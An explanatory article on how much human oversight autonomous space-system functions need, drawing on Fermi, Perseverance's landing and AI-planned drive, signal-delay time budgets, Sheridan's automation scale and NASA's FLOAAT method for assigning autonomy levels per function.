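# How much human oversight autonomous space systems need, by mission function

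## Spacecraft functions and forms of human oversight

Human oversight of a space system is people's ability to understand, approve, limit, stop or correct what the system does, before, during or after it acts. A spacecraft's functions are the separate tasks it carries out, such as keeping itself pointed, changing orbit or choosing what to observe. People oversee these functions to very different degrees, often on the same spacecraft. An example is the Fermi Gamma-ray Space Telescope, a NASA satellite that has surveyed the sky from low Earth orbit since 2008.

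Fermi controls its attitude (its orientation in space) without an operator steering it. The Fermi Science Support Center's *Alternative Observing Strategies*, a web page from 2013, describes the survey routine of that time. The telescope tilted to one side of its orbital plane and, once per orbit, rocked over to the other, following a predefined profile of 17 times and angles. When a gamma-ray burst (a brief, very energetic flash from deep space) exceeded a preset brightness, the onboard software interrupted the survey and turned the telescope towards the burst for two and a half hours.

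When Fermi changed orbit in 2012, however, people planned the manoeuvre and the spacecraft carried it out on its own. In March, Fermi's project scientist, Julie McEnery, learned from an automatically generated report that in a week the telescope would pass within about 700 feet of Cosmos 1805, a defunct Cold War spy satellite. By NASA's account, one team worked out how big a push Fermi needed and checked with military trackers that the new orbit was clear of other objects, while another chose the time of the burn and up to three backup times. Nobody had ever fired the thrusters, which NASA had fitted to take Fermi out of orbit at the end of its life. On April 3 the spacecraft turned, stowed its antenna and fired all its thrusters for one second, following procedures that engineers had written long before. The teams met a few hours later to review the result and decide whether Fermi needed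 a second burn. It did not, and the two satellites missed each other by six miles.

On March 16, 2018, the drive for one of Fermi's solar panels stuck. The spacecraft automatically entered what NASA's *Fermi Status Update* calls a "safe hold", with its instruments off, and engineers handled the rest of the recovery. They did not know why the drive had failed, but they put the craft at a fixed angle that kept sunlight on the stuck panel. They switched on one instrument on March 28 and the other on April 2, and both were observing again on April 8, more than three weeks after the fault.

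Fermi as a whole can't be classified as either autonomous or not, because only some parts of its operation are autonomous. Even a single function may be split between people and machines. In 2012 a computer flagged the danger, people decided how to respond, and the spacecraft carried out the decision. In 2018 the spacecraft's protection was automatic, but people handled the diagnosis and recovery. Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, in *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*, ran into the same difficulty when they designed flight-management software for a future NASA crewed vehicle. The literature they read treated complete autonomy as the goal of every system and compared finished machines by their intelligence. They found no standard method for determining how autonomous each function should be, which is what a designer needs to know.

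### The craft, the ground and the link between them

ECSS is the body that writes common standards for European space agencies and industry. Its *Glossary of terms* (2023) divides a space system into a space segment, which is the hardware in space; a ground segment, which monitors and controls that hardware; and a launch segment, which carries it to space. Shared facilities such as tracking networks form a support segment. Ground control, the people and equipment that command a spacecraft, is therefore part of the system, and moving a decision from the ground to the spacecraft is a transfer within that system. On a crewed vehicle, the astronauts can also make the decision. According to Proud and colleagues, NASA left most decisions in the Apollo programme to controllers on the ground, partly because computers were slow and had little memory, and the crew relied on those controllers when something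 went wrong.

Ground operators learn about a spacecraft's condition mainly from telemetry, which ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025) defines as all data generated on board, from battery readings to scientific measurements. They send instructions as telecommands, which can take effect on arrival or wait in an onboard schedule until a set time or position in the orbit. A person may therefore approve an action long before it happens, based on information that is out of date by the time the spacecraft acts.

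Both kinds of traffic depend on contact windows, the periods in which a ground station can communicate with the craft. Fermi sends and receives mainly through NASA's relay satellites, which makes these windows less of a constraint, but relays don't remove the delay caused by distance. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach a Mars rover, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. If a controller sees trouble in the telemetry and immediately sends a command to stop, the command therefore arrives about forty minutes after the event.

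Spacecraft usually rely on safe mode when a fault occurs and nobody can help. ECSS defines it as a mode that guarantees the craft's safety, keeps communication with the ground permanently available, and can last without help for significantly longer than the ground's reaction time. The slower the ground team's response, the longer the craft must be able to operate alone. A craft that cannot reach safe mode may drop to a "survival mode", in which contact can be intermittent and recovery extremely complex. The Hubble Space Telescope entered safe mode on April 23, 2024 because of a faulty gyroscope, and its team had it observing again on April 29 (NASA, 2024).

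### Automation, autonomy and the loop

Engineers distinguish automation from autonomy, but they do not all define the difference in the same way. *Autonomous Systems*, a NASA overview (Fong, 2018), describes an automated system as one that replaces human labour but still depends on command and control, such as a pre-planned set of instructions. Its example is the A-Train, a group of Earth-observing satellites that follow one another along the same orbital track. It defines autonomy as the ability to achieve goals while operating independently of external control, as the Curiosity rover does when it uses stereo cameras and onboard path planning to drive from point to point on Mars.

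Fermi's one-second burn was automation by this standard. Its turn towards a burst comes closer to autonomy, since nobody knew beforehand when or where it would turn. The burn would also count as autonomy under the looser European definition. ECSS defines on-board autonomy as any capability to manage operations without the ground for a given period, and the European levels of autonomy, as ADE's *Autonomy in Space Systems* summarises them, include carrying out plans that people wrote on the ground. Two engineers can therefore agree on what a spacecraft does but disagree about whether it is autonomous. Autonomy also doesn't imply artificial intelligence. NASA's taxonomy of autonomous systems separates the two and notes only that autonomy may use AI methods.

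The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe a person's role in a system's actions. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. *Perspectives on Level of Autonomy Decisions in Space Robotics* (Smith, Mott and Williams, 2024) applies these two terms to space robots, taking them from a 2012 Human Rights Watch report on autonomous weapons. A human is out of the loop when no person can intervene while the system acts. In space, physical limits on communication often prevent intervention. A controller may watch a Mars rover's telemetry closely and have the authority to stop it, but still be out of the loop for any action that ends before a command can arrive.

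### Sheridan's ten steps

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied how people supervise machines from a distance, proposed a finer scale with ten degrees of automation. The loop terms correspond to it roughly as follows.

| Step | What the computer does | Position of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | In the loop |
| 2 | Lists all the options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | In the loop |
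| 4 | Recommends one | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if a person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Carries it out unless a person vetoes it within a fixed time | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person | On the loop if the person can still stop it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person who asks | Usually out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform anyone | Usually out of the loop |
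| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to people | Out of the loop |

Apollo's re-planning belongs near the bottom of the scale because flight controllers did it. A drive by the Perseverance rover in December 2025 belongs in the middle, at step 4 or 5, because a computer suggested the route and people approved it. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes how a generative AI model analyzed images and slope data taken from orbit and proposed a continuous path with waypoints. Engineers then tested the drive commands on a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, before sending them to Mars.

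Fermi's burst alarm is higher, at step 7. The onboard software looks for a rise in the count rate in two or more detectors, classifies the event and immediately sends an alert to the ground without human approval. According to *Fermi Gamma-ray Space Telescope* (Thompson and Wilson-Hodge, 2022), astronomers typically have a first position for the burst within about 20 seconds.

Proud and colleagues noticed a weakness in the scale: steps 2 to 4 concern who makes the decision, while steps 5 to 9 concern how the system carries it out. A single number can hide this difference, and NASA's eight-level scale, which they developed, rates the two separately. Steps 7 to 9 also rank systems by what people find out, which is a poor guide to what people can still do. For example, a rover that reports every move ranks at step 7 even if each report arrives too late for people to act on it.

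### Oversight before, during and after the act

People exert much of their control over a spacecraft before it acts. They design the function, write its rules, test it and, for some actions, approve the particular plan. Perseverance's engineers did all their checking of the AI-planned route at this stage. *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI* reports that they wanted to confirm the rover could carry out the plan safely over two drives totalling 456 metres.

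People can oversee a spacecraft while it acts only if they have a working link and enough time. They can then monitor it, object within the fixed time allowed at Sheridan's step 6 (the veto window), or override the system by cancelling or replacing its decision. Engineers can also build in a hold point, where the craft pauses the sequence until it gets permission to continue. None of these measures would have helped during Fermi's burn, which lasted one second.

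Giving people more power to intervene does not always make a mission safer. Smith and colleagues interviewed five space-robotics professionals. One said that their company let people abort an operation to build trust in the system, although an abort at the wrong moment could raise the risk. Another worried about operators "grabbing the stick" and burning all the propellant. Five interviews are too few to establish how common such worries are, but they show that an override must also be designed and tested.

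After a spacecraft acts, people review what happened and correct the system or its next plan. Fermi's teams did so within hours of the burn. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* explains that the rover's drivers study a reconstruction of its December drive to understand why the rover took one path over the alternatives. People checked the route before the rover moved, but they could examine the choices it made along the way only afterwards.

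People can control a function by setting its rules and occasionally revising them, without controlling each act. SLAC's *LAT GRB Repoint Request Message to SC*, which gives flight-software requirements for Fermi's main telescope, defines the criteria for turning towards a gamma-ray burst as "ground-settable parameters". Engineers can raise the threshold if the telescope turns too often and lower it if the telescope misses events they care about. The mission's specifications, which SLAC also lists, require the observatory to return to its interrupted observation afterwards and to accept repointing commands from the ground. The burst monitor has its own programmable threshold and triggers on about 240 bursts a year. In 2009, after launch, its team added algorithms to catch flashes associated with lightning on Earth.

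This arrangement counts as oversight only if people can change the rule and learn what the system did under it. ECSS therefore requires that ground control be able to update by telecommand every parameter an autonomous operation uses, and that telemetry include the actions autonomous functions have taken. A rule still covers only what the people who wrote it foresaw. For everything else, the rule is in effect safe mode, in which the spacecraft protects itself, stops work and waits for people.

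### The main groups of function

Fong lists dozens of places where NASA could use autonomy, and most of them fall into a few groups. Flight and landing include launch, launch abort and descent to a planet's surface. Proud and colleagues point out that on crewed vehicles, some life-or-death decisions in these phases must be made in a split second. Fault management means detecting, isolating and repairing failures, and these stages can run at very different speeds, as they did with Fermi's stuck panel. Collision avoidance deals with conjunctions, which are predicted close approaches between objects in orbit. Fermi's operators had nearly a week to deal with one, enough time for people to assess the situation several times.

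Science functions are choosing what to observe, where to drive and which data to send home. If the Fermi telescope turns needlessly, it loses some hours of survey time and then resumes work. Docking and servicing bring two craft together, so an error by one can damage both, and sometimes one of them has people aboard. Military spacecraft perform many of the same tasks, but some also respond to attacks, which may put people on the other side at risk as well.

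## What decides how much human control a function allows and needs

Time mostly determines how much human control a function allows, because a person can affect an action only if information reaches them, and their instruction reaches the spacecraft, before it is too late. How much control a function needs depends on how serious an error would be, who would suffer from it, and whether a person would make fewer errors than the machine. A Mars lander touches down without anyone's approval because nobody on Earth could respond in time, so its autonomy doesn't show that its engineers considered the decisions minor or trusted a computer more than themselves.

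### The time budget

A person can approve an action before a spacecraft takes it only if

*time available > detection time + wait for contact + 2 × one-way signal delay + human decision time + execution time*

The time available runs from the event that calls for a decision until a decision can no longer make a difference. For faults, NASA's *Fault Management Handbook* (2012), an unapproved draft for the agency's engineers, calls this "time to criticality". Detection time is how long the event takes to show up in the data, which can be long if the craft records the relevant reading only occasionally. The wait for contact lasts until a link opens. The signal delay counts twice because telemetry must come down and a telecommand must go up. Human decision time is the time people take in between to process and display the data, work out what happened, discuss it, write the commands and get permission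 to send them. Execution time is how long the craft takes to process and carry out the command.

A veto doesn't shorten this total time, since the notice must still reach the ground and the objection must still reach the craft. The only difference is that if people run out of time, the craft goes ahead instead of waiting.

Radio signals travel about 300,000 kilometres a second, so the delay follows from the distance.

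| Location | Round-trip signal time | Wait for contact | Largest term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit | A few hundredths of a second at most | Often up to 90 minutes | Wait for contact |
| Geostationary orbit | About 0.24 seconds | Normally none | Human decision |
| Moon | About 2.6 seconds | None while the link is up | Human decision |
| Mars | About 6 to 44 minutes | Hours or days; about two weeks around solar conjunction | Signal delay while the link is up, otherwise the wait |

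A satellite in low Earth orbit is usually out of contact with the ground. ESA's *Downlink delay* (2015) gives a typical orbit of about 100 minutes, which generally leaves ten for sending data down. If a fault occurs just as contact ends, operators learn of it some 90 minutes later. If they can respond within the ten-minute pass, they can send a command immediately. If they need half an hour, the command has to wait for the following pass, more than three hours after the fault. A single station also misses some orbits because the Earth turns beneath the satellite (LeoDOS, *Ground ↔ Satellite*). Operators can shorten the wait by using a network of stations. Merlin, writing in *KSATlite 10 years 8 minutes to make it count* for a company that runs such a network, puts its traffic at more than 5,500 contacts a day.

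Geostationary satellites orbit at about 36,000 kilometres, where they keep pace with the Earth's rotation, according to ESA's *The life of a mission*. A ground station can therefore keep one in view constantly, and people account for nearly all of the response time. The time they need is the hardest part to quantify. *Future Exploration Missions' Tasks Associated with the Risk of Inadequate Design* (Marquez, Adelstein and colleagues, 2017) notes that operators typically have longer to respond to faults than to steer a vehicle. For aircraft flying over the Earth, where the link is just as immediate, NASA's draft handbook suggests that ground operators may handle faults that take more than 30 to 60 seconds to become critical.

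A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to travel the roughly 384,000 kilometres to the Moon. People can still approve most actions at that distance, but steering by hand becomes awkward. A lander descending at 30 metres a second falls almost 80 metres between taking a picture and the earliest moment a reply from Earth can arrive. Communication links can also fail or be unavailable. *Artificial Intelligence* (Frank, 2019), an overview of NASA's work on autonomy for astronauts, describes a requirement that Gateway, a station planned for the Moon's vicinity, be able to run for up to 21 days without support from the ground when no crew is aboard.

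Mars is about 55 million to 400 million kilometres from Earth, according to Science News Explores' *Here's how to build an internet on Mars*, so a signal takes 3 to 22 minutes each way. (The article gives 4 to 24 minutes, slightly more than its distances imply.) *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, by McBrayer, Chai and Judd, also gives a maximum of about 22 minutes. The 20 minutes often quoted for a Mars rover is therefore close to the longest delay.

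The wait for contact can be far longer than that during solar conjunction, when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and disturbs the radio link. This happens roughly every 26 months. For 2034 to 2049, McBrayer and colleagues calculated that the outage would average about 3 days if signals stay usable to within one degree of the Sun, and almost 20 days if they stay usable only to within three degrees. In 2019, operators of the Curiosity rover stopped sending commands for about two weeks and relied on plans they had sent weeks before, according to *Communications with Curiosity during solar conjunction*. Sending commands at such times is risky even if a signal might get through, because a spacecraft could act on a corrupted command, according to *Mars Missions Stop in Their Tracks*. A relay spacecraft well away from Earth could send signals around the Sun, but McBrayer and colleagues estimate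 that the detour would add about five minutes each way.

Engineers can change parts of this budget, for instance by splitting a response in two. In an example from NASA's handbook, software switches off a failing unit before it does lasting damage, and operators later restore the function. The operators may have days to do this, because they only have to finish before the mission loses too much science. Fermi's safe hold in 2018 worked in the same way.

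Another method is to move the human decision closer to the machine. In an experiment Frank describes, astronauts on the International Space Station spent seven months managing a water analyser and some laptops that ground teams normally look after, with software to help them plan and diagnose faults. The crew and software managed the analyser correctly 88% of the time. Frank gives no figure for ground controllers doing the same job, and the equipment was not critical, so the result supports the idea but does not show that a small crew could take over a spacecraft's vital systems.

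### Landing on Mars

When the Perseverance rover landed on February 18, 2021, its signals took 11 minutes and 22 seconds to reach Earth, but the descent lasted only about seven minutes. The rover was already on the ground when the mission team received word that it had entered the atmosphere, as NASA JPL's *Perseverance's Stages of Descent* points out. If the team had replied immediately, taking no time to detect a problem or decide what to do, the reply would have arrived 22 minutes and 44 seconds after entry, almost 16 minutes after touchdown. Even with Mars at its closest, a signal's round trip would take up six minutes of the seven-minute descent.

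NASA JPL's press kit, written before the landing, describes the decisions the spacecraft had to make during those minutes. It entered the atmosphere at about 19,500 kilometres an hour and adjusted its path with small thrusters. About four minutes later, its computer had to open the parachute at a moment it calculated from the distance to the target. After the heat shield fell away, a camera photographed the ground. The computer used the first three images to make a rough estimate of its position, then refined the estimate every second, aiming for an accuracy of about 40 metres in less than ten seconds. It then picked the safest landing site within reach and could move the touchdown point by up to 600 metres.

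Before Perseverance landed, people had chosen Jezero Crater and the target area and stored all the commands on board, according to NASASpaceflight's *NASA, Perseverance in epicly successful entry, descent, and landing at Jezero Crater* (2021). They had also steered the craft on the way. The schedule for the last 45 days before landing had room for two course corrections, for which navigators estimated the craft's position and planned the thruster firings. The signal delay was about the same as during the landing, but the navigators had days to work with. Delegating decisions to the craft also gave people more landing sites to choose from. JPL considered Jezero, with its cliffs and boulder fields, a possible site only because the craft could time its parachute and choose its landing point itself.

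### When a person ought to decide

Even when there is enough time, people don't need to approve everything. Engineers often begin with how severe and how likely a failure is. Bajwa's *Leverage Points for Systems Health Management of Autonomous Systems* sets out a ladder of responses based on NASA missions. A very unlikely or very minor failure may need no automatic response. Above that, the craft can record the fault in its telemetry, alert operators or put itself into safe mode. Further up, people take over again, first with direct commands, then a new command sequence and finally new flight software.

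Severity depends partly on how much loss the mission's owner can accept. NASA sorts its missions into classes by tolerance for risk. According to NASA's handbook, the team on a class A mission, where tolerance is low, might do extensive analysis to show that the mission can survive a particular failure. A class C team may accept the risk and leave people to deal with the failure if it happens.

Whether people can undo an error matters as much as its size. An operator can turn back a telescope that points at the wrong star, but can't recover burned propellant. The risk of an irreversible error is a reason to require human approval, but waiting for approval can also do permanent harm. NASA's handbook compares two observation missions, a comet flyby and a survey of the Earth's surface. The flyby offers one short chance to collect all the data, so a spacecraft that stops to ask for help after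 a fault may lose the whole mission. NASA concludes that it must be able to recover by itself. After the same fault, the survey craft can stop, protect itself and wait for operators, because it will pass over the same ground again.

The need for human control also depends on who could be hurt. The handbook gives fault management a different first priority on different missions: saving the mission when nobody is aboard, saving the crew when somebody is, and avoiding harm to the other vehicle when two work together. An aircraft in trouble over the Earth may do better to crash deliberately in an acceptable place than to fly on and risk losing control near people, while one exploring another planet may be free to crash uncontrolled at the end of its mission. An owner can risk its own machine, but the case for a human decision is stronger when the people in danger had no part in accepting the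 risk. John Horack, an aerospace policy professor quoted in Durrett's *Autonomy On Orbit*, makes a similar distinction between turning a telescope towards a false alarm, which an operator can tolerate, and satellites encouraging a military strike.

Predictability matters because designers have to write a machine's rules in advance. A satellite that does one thing in one orbit can use the same fault responses throughout its life. A Mars rover needs different ones for launch, cruise, landing and driving, and its designers may have missed something at each change of phase. Atmospheric entry is hard to predict even when every part works, because the air's density varies and gusts can jolt the craft in ways that resemble a failure. People have an advantage in unfamiliar situations because they can reinterpret the problem.

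They do this well only if they know what is going on. NASA's handbook warns that astronauts who can override an approaching cargo craft may call off the docking over a harmless fault they don't understand. Delay makes such misunderstandings more likely and the work harder. Frank describes simulations with delays of up to five seconds for the Moon, 50 seconds for a near-Earth object and 300 seconds for Mars, in which the mental workload of crews and controllers generally rose with the delay. Planning and fault-finding software reduced that workload. Spacecraft computers also have limitations. Phillip Cunio, an engineering professor whom Durrett also interviewed, points out that processors in orbit are several generations behind those on the ground, and that a satellite may lack the latest information.

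These factors have no common unit, and they often conflict. In 2003, Proud and colleagues had engineers score such factors in a questionnaire, but somebody still had to judge how much each one mattered.

### Grave decisions in seconds

The conflict is sharpest when a function needs human judgement but leaves no time for it. NASA's *Failure Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems Recommended Best Practices* (2023) lists opening parachutes and activating abort systems among the functions whose failure can kill a crew. Humans would make these decisions if only the consequences mattered, but faults during descent and landing become critical within seconds or milliseconds, and the handbook concludes that the protection of every flight-critical part must be on board and fully automated during these phases. Some military responses may leave people as little time.

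Engineers usually respond by deciding in advance what the machine should protect first, what counts as danger and what to do about it. The machine then applies those decisions when the situation arises. For example, a computer can apply preset rules for destroying a rocket that strays off course.

Engineers express much of this judgement as numbers. Bajwa describes how they choose which quantities a spacecraft monitors, such as the pressure in a propellant tank, and give each an outer pair of limits (red) and an inner pair (yellow). They also set a "persistence", the length of time a reading must stay beyond a limit before the computer treats it as real. A shorter persistence makes the craft react sooner to a real failure but also more often to a noisy sensor, so engineers have to decide whether a late reaction or a false alarm is worse. It is better to decide this months before launch, when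 they can debate it with colleagues and test it in a simulator, than in the last seconds of a descent.

The drawback is that people must judge a situation they can only imagine. If they imagine it wrongly, the machine will still promptly carry out their mistaken decision.

### Events nobody foresaw

Bajwa mentions three cases that show what can go wrong. A month after the launch of the Saturn probe Cassini, engineers pressurised its propellant tanks for the first time and found that the main pressure regulator leaked. The leak introduced failures that the fault protection did not cover, so they had to redesign the fault protection, including how it used thresholds. The Curiosity rover's computer reset itself unexpectedly because of a processor bug. The Kepler space telescope entered safe mode several times because sensor noise triggered its fault protection rules when there was no fault.

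Cassini's engineers also knowingly accepted some risks. They required that no credible single failure stop the mission from meeting its objectives, but they exempted 18 items, including a burst propellant tank and an exploding engine chamber. They relied on large design margins to make these failures improbable and had no backup if one occurred.

In all three cases, the spacecraft survived long enough for people to investigate and change something. Safe mode exists for this purpose, and NASA's handbook recommends it as the default response in free flight to any failure that no other rule covers. Rules written in advance therefore don't need to cover every failure if the spacecraft can recognise that something is wrong and stop.

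A lander halfway through its descent cannot stop. NASA's software-engineering guidance for crewed vehicles says that a system can't detect or isolate every catastrophic fault in time, and that recovery is not always possible even when it does. *'7 minutes of terror'* (2021) reports that shortly before Perseverance landed, Matt Wallace of the mission team said almost half the spacecraft sent to the surface of Mars had failed. That figure shows how risky landing was when people handed it over completely to the spacecraft, but it covers decades of very different machines and all causes of failure, so it can't show how many were lost to an event their rules didn't cover.

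NASA's handbook advises engineers to make everything sensitive to faults during descent and landing either highly reliable or redundant, with a backup that can take over quickly. This protects the craft much better against a broken part than against a mistaken rule in the software, because a backup computer running the same software will apply the same rule.

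## Assigning a level of autonomy to each function

Once engineers know how much time a function allows and how serious an error would be, they must turn that knowledge into a requirement a programmer can implement, such as "the computer may fire this engine without human approval". In 2003, Proud and colleagues at NASA developed a method for doing this one function at a time, which NASA later named the Function-specific Level of Autonomy and Automation Tool (FLOAAT). They also published their scores for 137 functions, so anyone can check how the method works in practice.

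They needed it for SMART, a prototype flight manager for the Orbital Space Plane, which NASA also wanted to launch without a crew as an emergency rescue craft. SMART sat above the guidance software that steers the vehicle and would act only when a reading or a prediction departed from the plan.

### From a function to two limits

The engineers split the flight manager into functions as narrow as "predict ascent propellant usage" and assigned each to one of four classes. Observe functions gather, monitor and filter data. Orient functions analyse the data and make predictions to produce a list of options. Decide functions rank the options, and Act functions carry out the chosen one. The classes come from the OODA loop, which the American officer John Boyd devised in the 1970s for fighter pilots.

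Someone who knows the function then answers a questionnaire about it, mostly on a five-point scale from low to high. The questionnaire has 35 questions according to the paper, but the version printed there for Decide functions has 33.

Nineteen of the printed questions concern trust, such as whether designers can foresee every case and whether a person can understand the function well enough to know when to override it. Another is how much a person must interpret the computer's output. The paper's example is an ascent in which an engine is about to shut down and the computer ranks Morón, in Spain, as the best place for an emergency landing. A person knows that the faulty engine will run for another 20 seconds and that secondary engines will then light, so they can see that Zaragoza is better. The computer changes its ranking only after those 20 seconds. A function that needs this kind of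 interpretation is harder to automate.

The other 14 questions are for weighing the effort of automating a function against the benefits. The effort includes the lines of code, design time and testing required. The benefits depend on the time available, the function's importance to the safety of the vehicle and crew, and the work that automation would save. They also depend on boredom, because bored people make more mistakes.

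A spreadsheet weights the answers and calculates two limits. The trust limit is the highest level of autonomy at which people would trust the function, and the cost-benefit limit is the level that gives the best return. An early version produced a single number, but the engineers found that it mixed two different obstacles, because people won't use a system they distrust, however cheap or clever it is, and even a fully trusted system may not be worth building.

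NASA had met both obstacles before. In the thesis *Methodology for Prototyping Increased Levels of Automation for Spacecraft Rendezvous Functions*, Hart (2007), one of the method's three designers, writes that crews and controllers on early spacecraft sometimes disabled automated functions because they didn't trust them. The Space Shuttle's designers dropped many planned automatic functions because of cost and schedule.

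The last step is to take the lower of the two limits and find the matching level on the scale for that class. The engineers can design to that level or try to raise it. If the trust limit is lower, they can run tests and train the users. If the cost-benefit limit is lower, they have to make the function cheaper or more useful.

### The eight levels of action

Each class has its own scale, from level 1, where people do everything, to level 8, where the computer does everything. The Act scale matters most for oversight because it shows which actions a person can still stop.

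| Act level | Who carries out the action | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only a person | Control the action entirely |
| 2 | A person, with the computer standing by for contingencies | Control the action |
| 3 | The computer, after a person approves | Approve or refuse |
| 4 | The computer, unless a person objects | Veto within a time that programmers fixed in advance |
| 5 | The computer, unless a person objects | Veto within a time that depends on the situation |
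| 6 | The computer, which then informs people | Override after execution |
| 7 | The computer, which informs people only if the situation requires it | Override after execution |
| 8 | The computer | Nothing |

From level 3 to level 7, a person also stands by for contingencies. The largest change in human authority comes between levels 3 and 4, because if the operator is distracted, nothing happens at level 3 but the computer goes ahead at level 4. At level 6, people can no longer object before the computer acts, so the override helps only if they can still undo the action.

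The other three scales describe what people see and whose judgement takes precedence. At level 4 of the Observe scale, for example, the computer gathers and displays all the data and highlights what is relevant. At level 8 it displays nothing. On the Decide scale, people and the computer both rank the options at levels 3 and 4. The human ranking takes precedence at level 3 and the computer's at level 4.

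### An abort on the launch pad

A pad abort is an escape from a rocket that is still on the ground. Proud and colleagues split the abort into four functions, one from each class.

| Function | Class | Trust limit | Cost-benefit limit | Lower limit | Nearest description on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Observe | 4.00 | 7.38 | 4.00 | The computer displays all data and highlights what is relevant |
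| Evaluation | Orient | 5.74 | 6.25 | 5.74 | The computer interprets the data and shows people all the results |
| Decision | Decide | 5.84 | 6.50 | 5.84 | The computer ranks the options and shows a shortlist with reasons |
| Execution | Act | 6.76 | 6.63 | 6.63 | The computer acts, and people can override it only afterwards |

This arrangement gives people little ability to stop the computer, although they can see a great deal. The execution score lies between levels 6 and 7, so the computer would start the abort without waiting for human approval. That suits a function in which waiting could kill the crew, but the override is of little use once the escape has begun.

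The four functions run in sequence, so if the software had to wait for a person to pick out the important readings, its speed at the other three stages would be useless. The monitoring score therefore makes sense only if people see the data at the same time as the software and the software doesn't depend on them.

Two functions with lower scores show why it helps to set the trust and cost-benefit limits separately. Assessing a manoeuvre to avoid debris is an Orient function with a score of 3.88, close to the level at which the computer makes predictions and a person interprets them. Its trust limit was slightly higher, at 4.09, so the cost-benefit limit determined the score. The gap is wider for evaluating the risk of a collision with debris, where the engineers would have trusted a level of 5.74 but found only 4.00 worth building. That judgement suited a crewed vehicle that flew a few short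 missions, but an operator with thousands of satellites would get far more use out of the same software.

Ranking the priorities for leaving orbit scored 3.00 on the Decide scale, which means the computer would also rank them but the human ranking would take precedence. The score came from the trust limit, which was lower than the cost-benefit limit of 3.88, so cheaper software would not have raised the score. To raise it, NASA would have had to convince people that the computer's ranking was good.

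Diagnosing the effects of a degraded system in orbit received the lowest score, 2.88, although it could have scored 4.71 based on trust alone. Automating this work may have looked like poor value because NASA's controllers already had rules for it and usually had time to apply them.

### Ascent compared with orbit

The engineers reported that ascent functions tended to be more autonomous than those in other phases, and averages of their published scores support this.

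| Mean score | Ascent (23 functions) | Orbit (33 functions) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust limit | 5.59 | 4.81 |
| Cost-benefit limit | 6.57 | 4.46 |
| Lower of the two | 5.53 | 4.24 |
| Lower limit, Observe only | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Lower limit, Orient only | 5.73 | 4.51 |
| Lower limit, Decide only | 5.67 | 3.97 |
| Lower limit, Act only | 5.91 | No functions |

The mean lower limit was 4.80 for the 55 prelaunch functions and 4.45 for the 26 entry functions. The gap between ascent and orbit appears within the Orient and Decide classes as well as in the overall means. The mix of functions therefore does not explain it, although the orbit list has no Act functions, which tend to score high.

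Most of the difference comes from the cost-benefit limit, which drops by about two levels between ascent and orbit. During ascent, a computer can respond in milliseconds when a person can't, so automation is worth a lot, and trust was the lower limit for 21 of the 23 ascent functions. In orbit, people usually have time to do the work themselves, and cost-benefit was the lower limit for 23 of the 33 orbit functions.

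### How far to rely on the scores

Proud and colleagues called the assessment subjective and suggested averaging the answers of several people with the right mix of backgrounds. They had not yet calibrated the spreadsheet, so a result of 5 did not necessarily match level 5 on the scale. Until then, they wrote, the scores were mainly useful for showing that one function leaned towards more autonomy than another. The pad-abort descriptions above are therefore approximate, and the decimals mean very little.

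Even the ranking becomes doubtful when it compares functions from different classes. The engineers said that Decide functions tended to be the least autonomous in every phase because NASA was used to having humans make most decisions. But in their table, Decide functions average 5.67 during ascent, compared with 4.00 for Observe functions. Decide functions also score higher before launch and during entry, and score lower only in orbit, by 0.03. The engineers' claim holds in all four phases if the Observe functions are left out.

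The Observe scores look artificial. Of the 30 Observe functions, 29 have a trust limit of exactly 4.00, from checking ground updates to monitoring for a pad abort. A cap in the spreadsheet is a more likely explanation than people answering so many questions about such different tasks and reaching the same total each time. Similarly, none of the 54 Orient functions has a trust limit above 6.00, and 13 have exactly 6.00. One question, on whether people must be able to override the function, does cap the result if the answer is yes.

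The paper gives mixed guidance on comparing levels across classes. It states that the steps between levels are roughly the same size on all four scales, but also that a 5 for an Act function does not imply the same costs or training as a 5 for an Orient function. The second statement is safer to follow. The debris assessment at 3.88 and the deorbit priorities at 3.00 are on different scales, so the 0.88 difference has no clear meaning.

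Taking the lower limit causes a more serious problem, because a shortage of time raises the limit in one half of the questionnaire and lowers it in the other. In the cost-benefit half, a decision needed within milliseconds calls for more autonomy because no person could make it. In the trust half, the notes say that controllers may have no time during ascent to solve an unforeseen problem, so designers must foresee more cases themselves. The notes treat this added difficulty as a reason for less autonomy. If the trust limit is lower, it applies however urgent the function is.

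Safety has the same weakness, because the questions about the vehicle and crew count toward the cost-benefit limit. For 21 of the 23 ascent functions, the answers affected the final score only by keeping that limit above the trust limit. If an Act function leaves one second for a response and has a trust limit of 3, the method returns "wait for approval", which nobody can give in time. The engineers' remedy is to test the function and train its users until the trust limit rises. That is sensible during design, but it means the lower limit reflects how much testing and training remain, and the vehicle may not be able to fly at that level.

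The printed questions also don't cover whether anyone can undo the action or whether it could hurt people outside the vehicle. Both bear heavily on whether a person should decide. Leaving out harm to people outside may have seemed harmless for a crewed capsule, but an engineer who used the questionnaire for a servicing craft or a military satellite would have to add a question about that risk.

### A later trial on rendezvous

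The tool's original scales covered only the division of work between people and computers, and the 2003 paper listed the division between ground and spacecraft as a gap. By 2007 the tool had reached version 4.0, which, according to Hart, kept eight levels of "automation" for people and computers and added a separate scale with five levels of "autonomy" for ground and spacecraft, counting astronauts as part of the spacecraft. A crew that flew entirely by hand and without help from Earth would therefore have the lowest level of automation and the highest level of autonomy.

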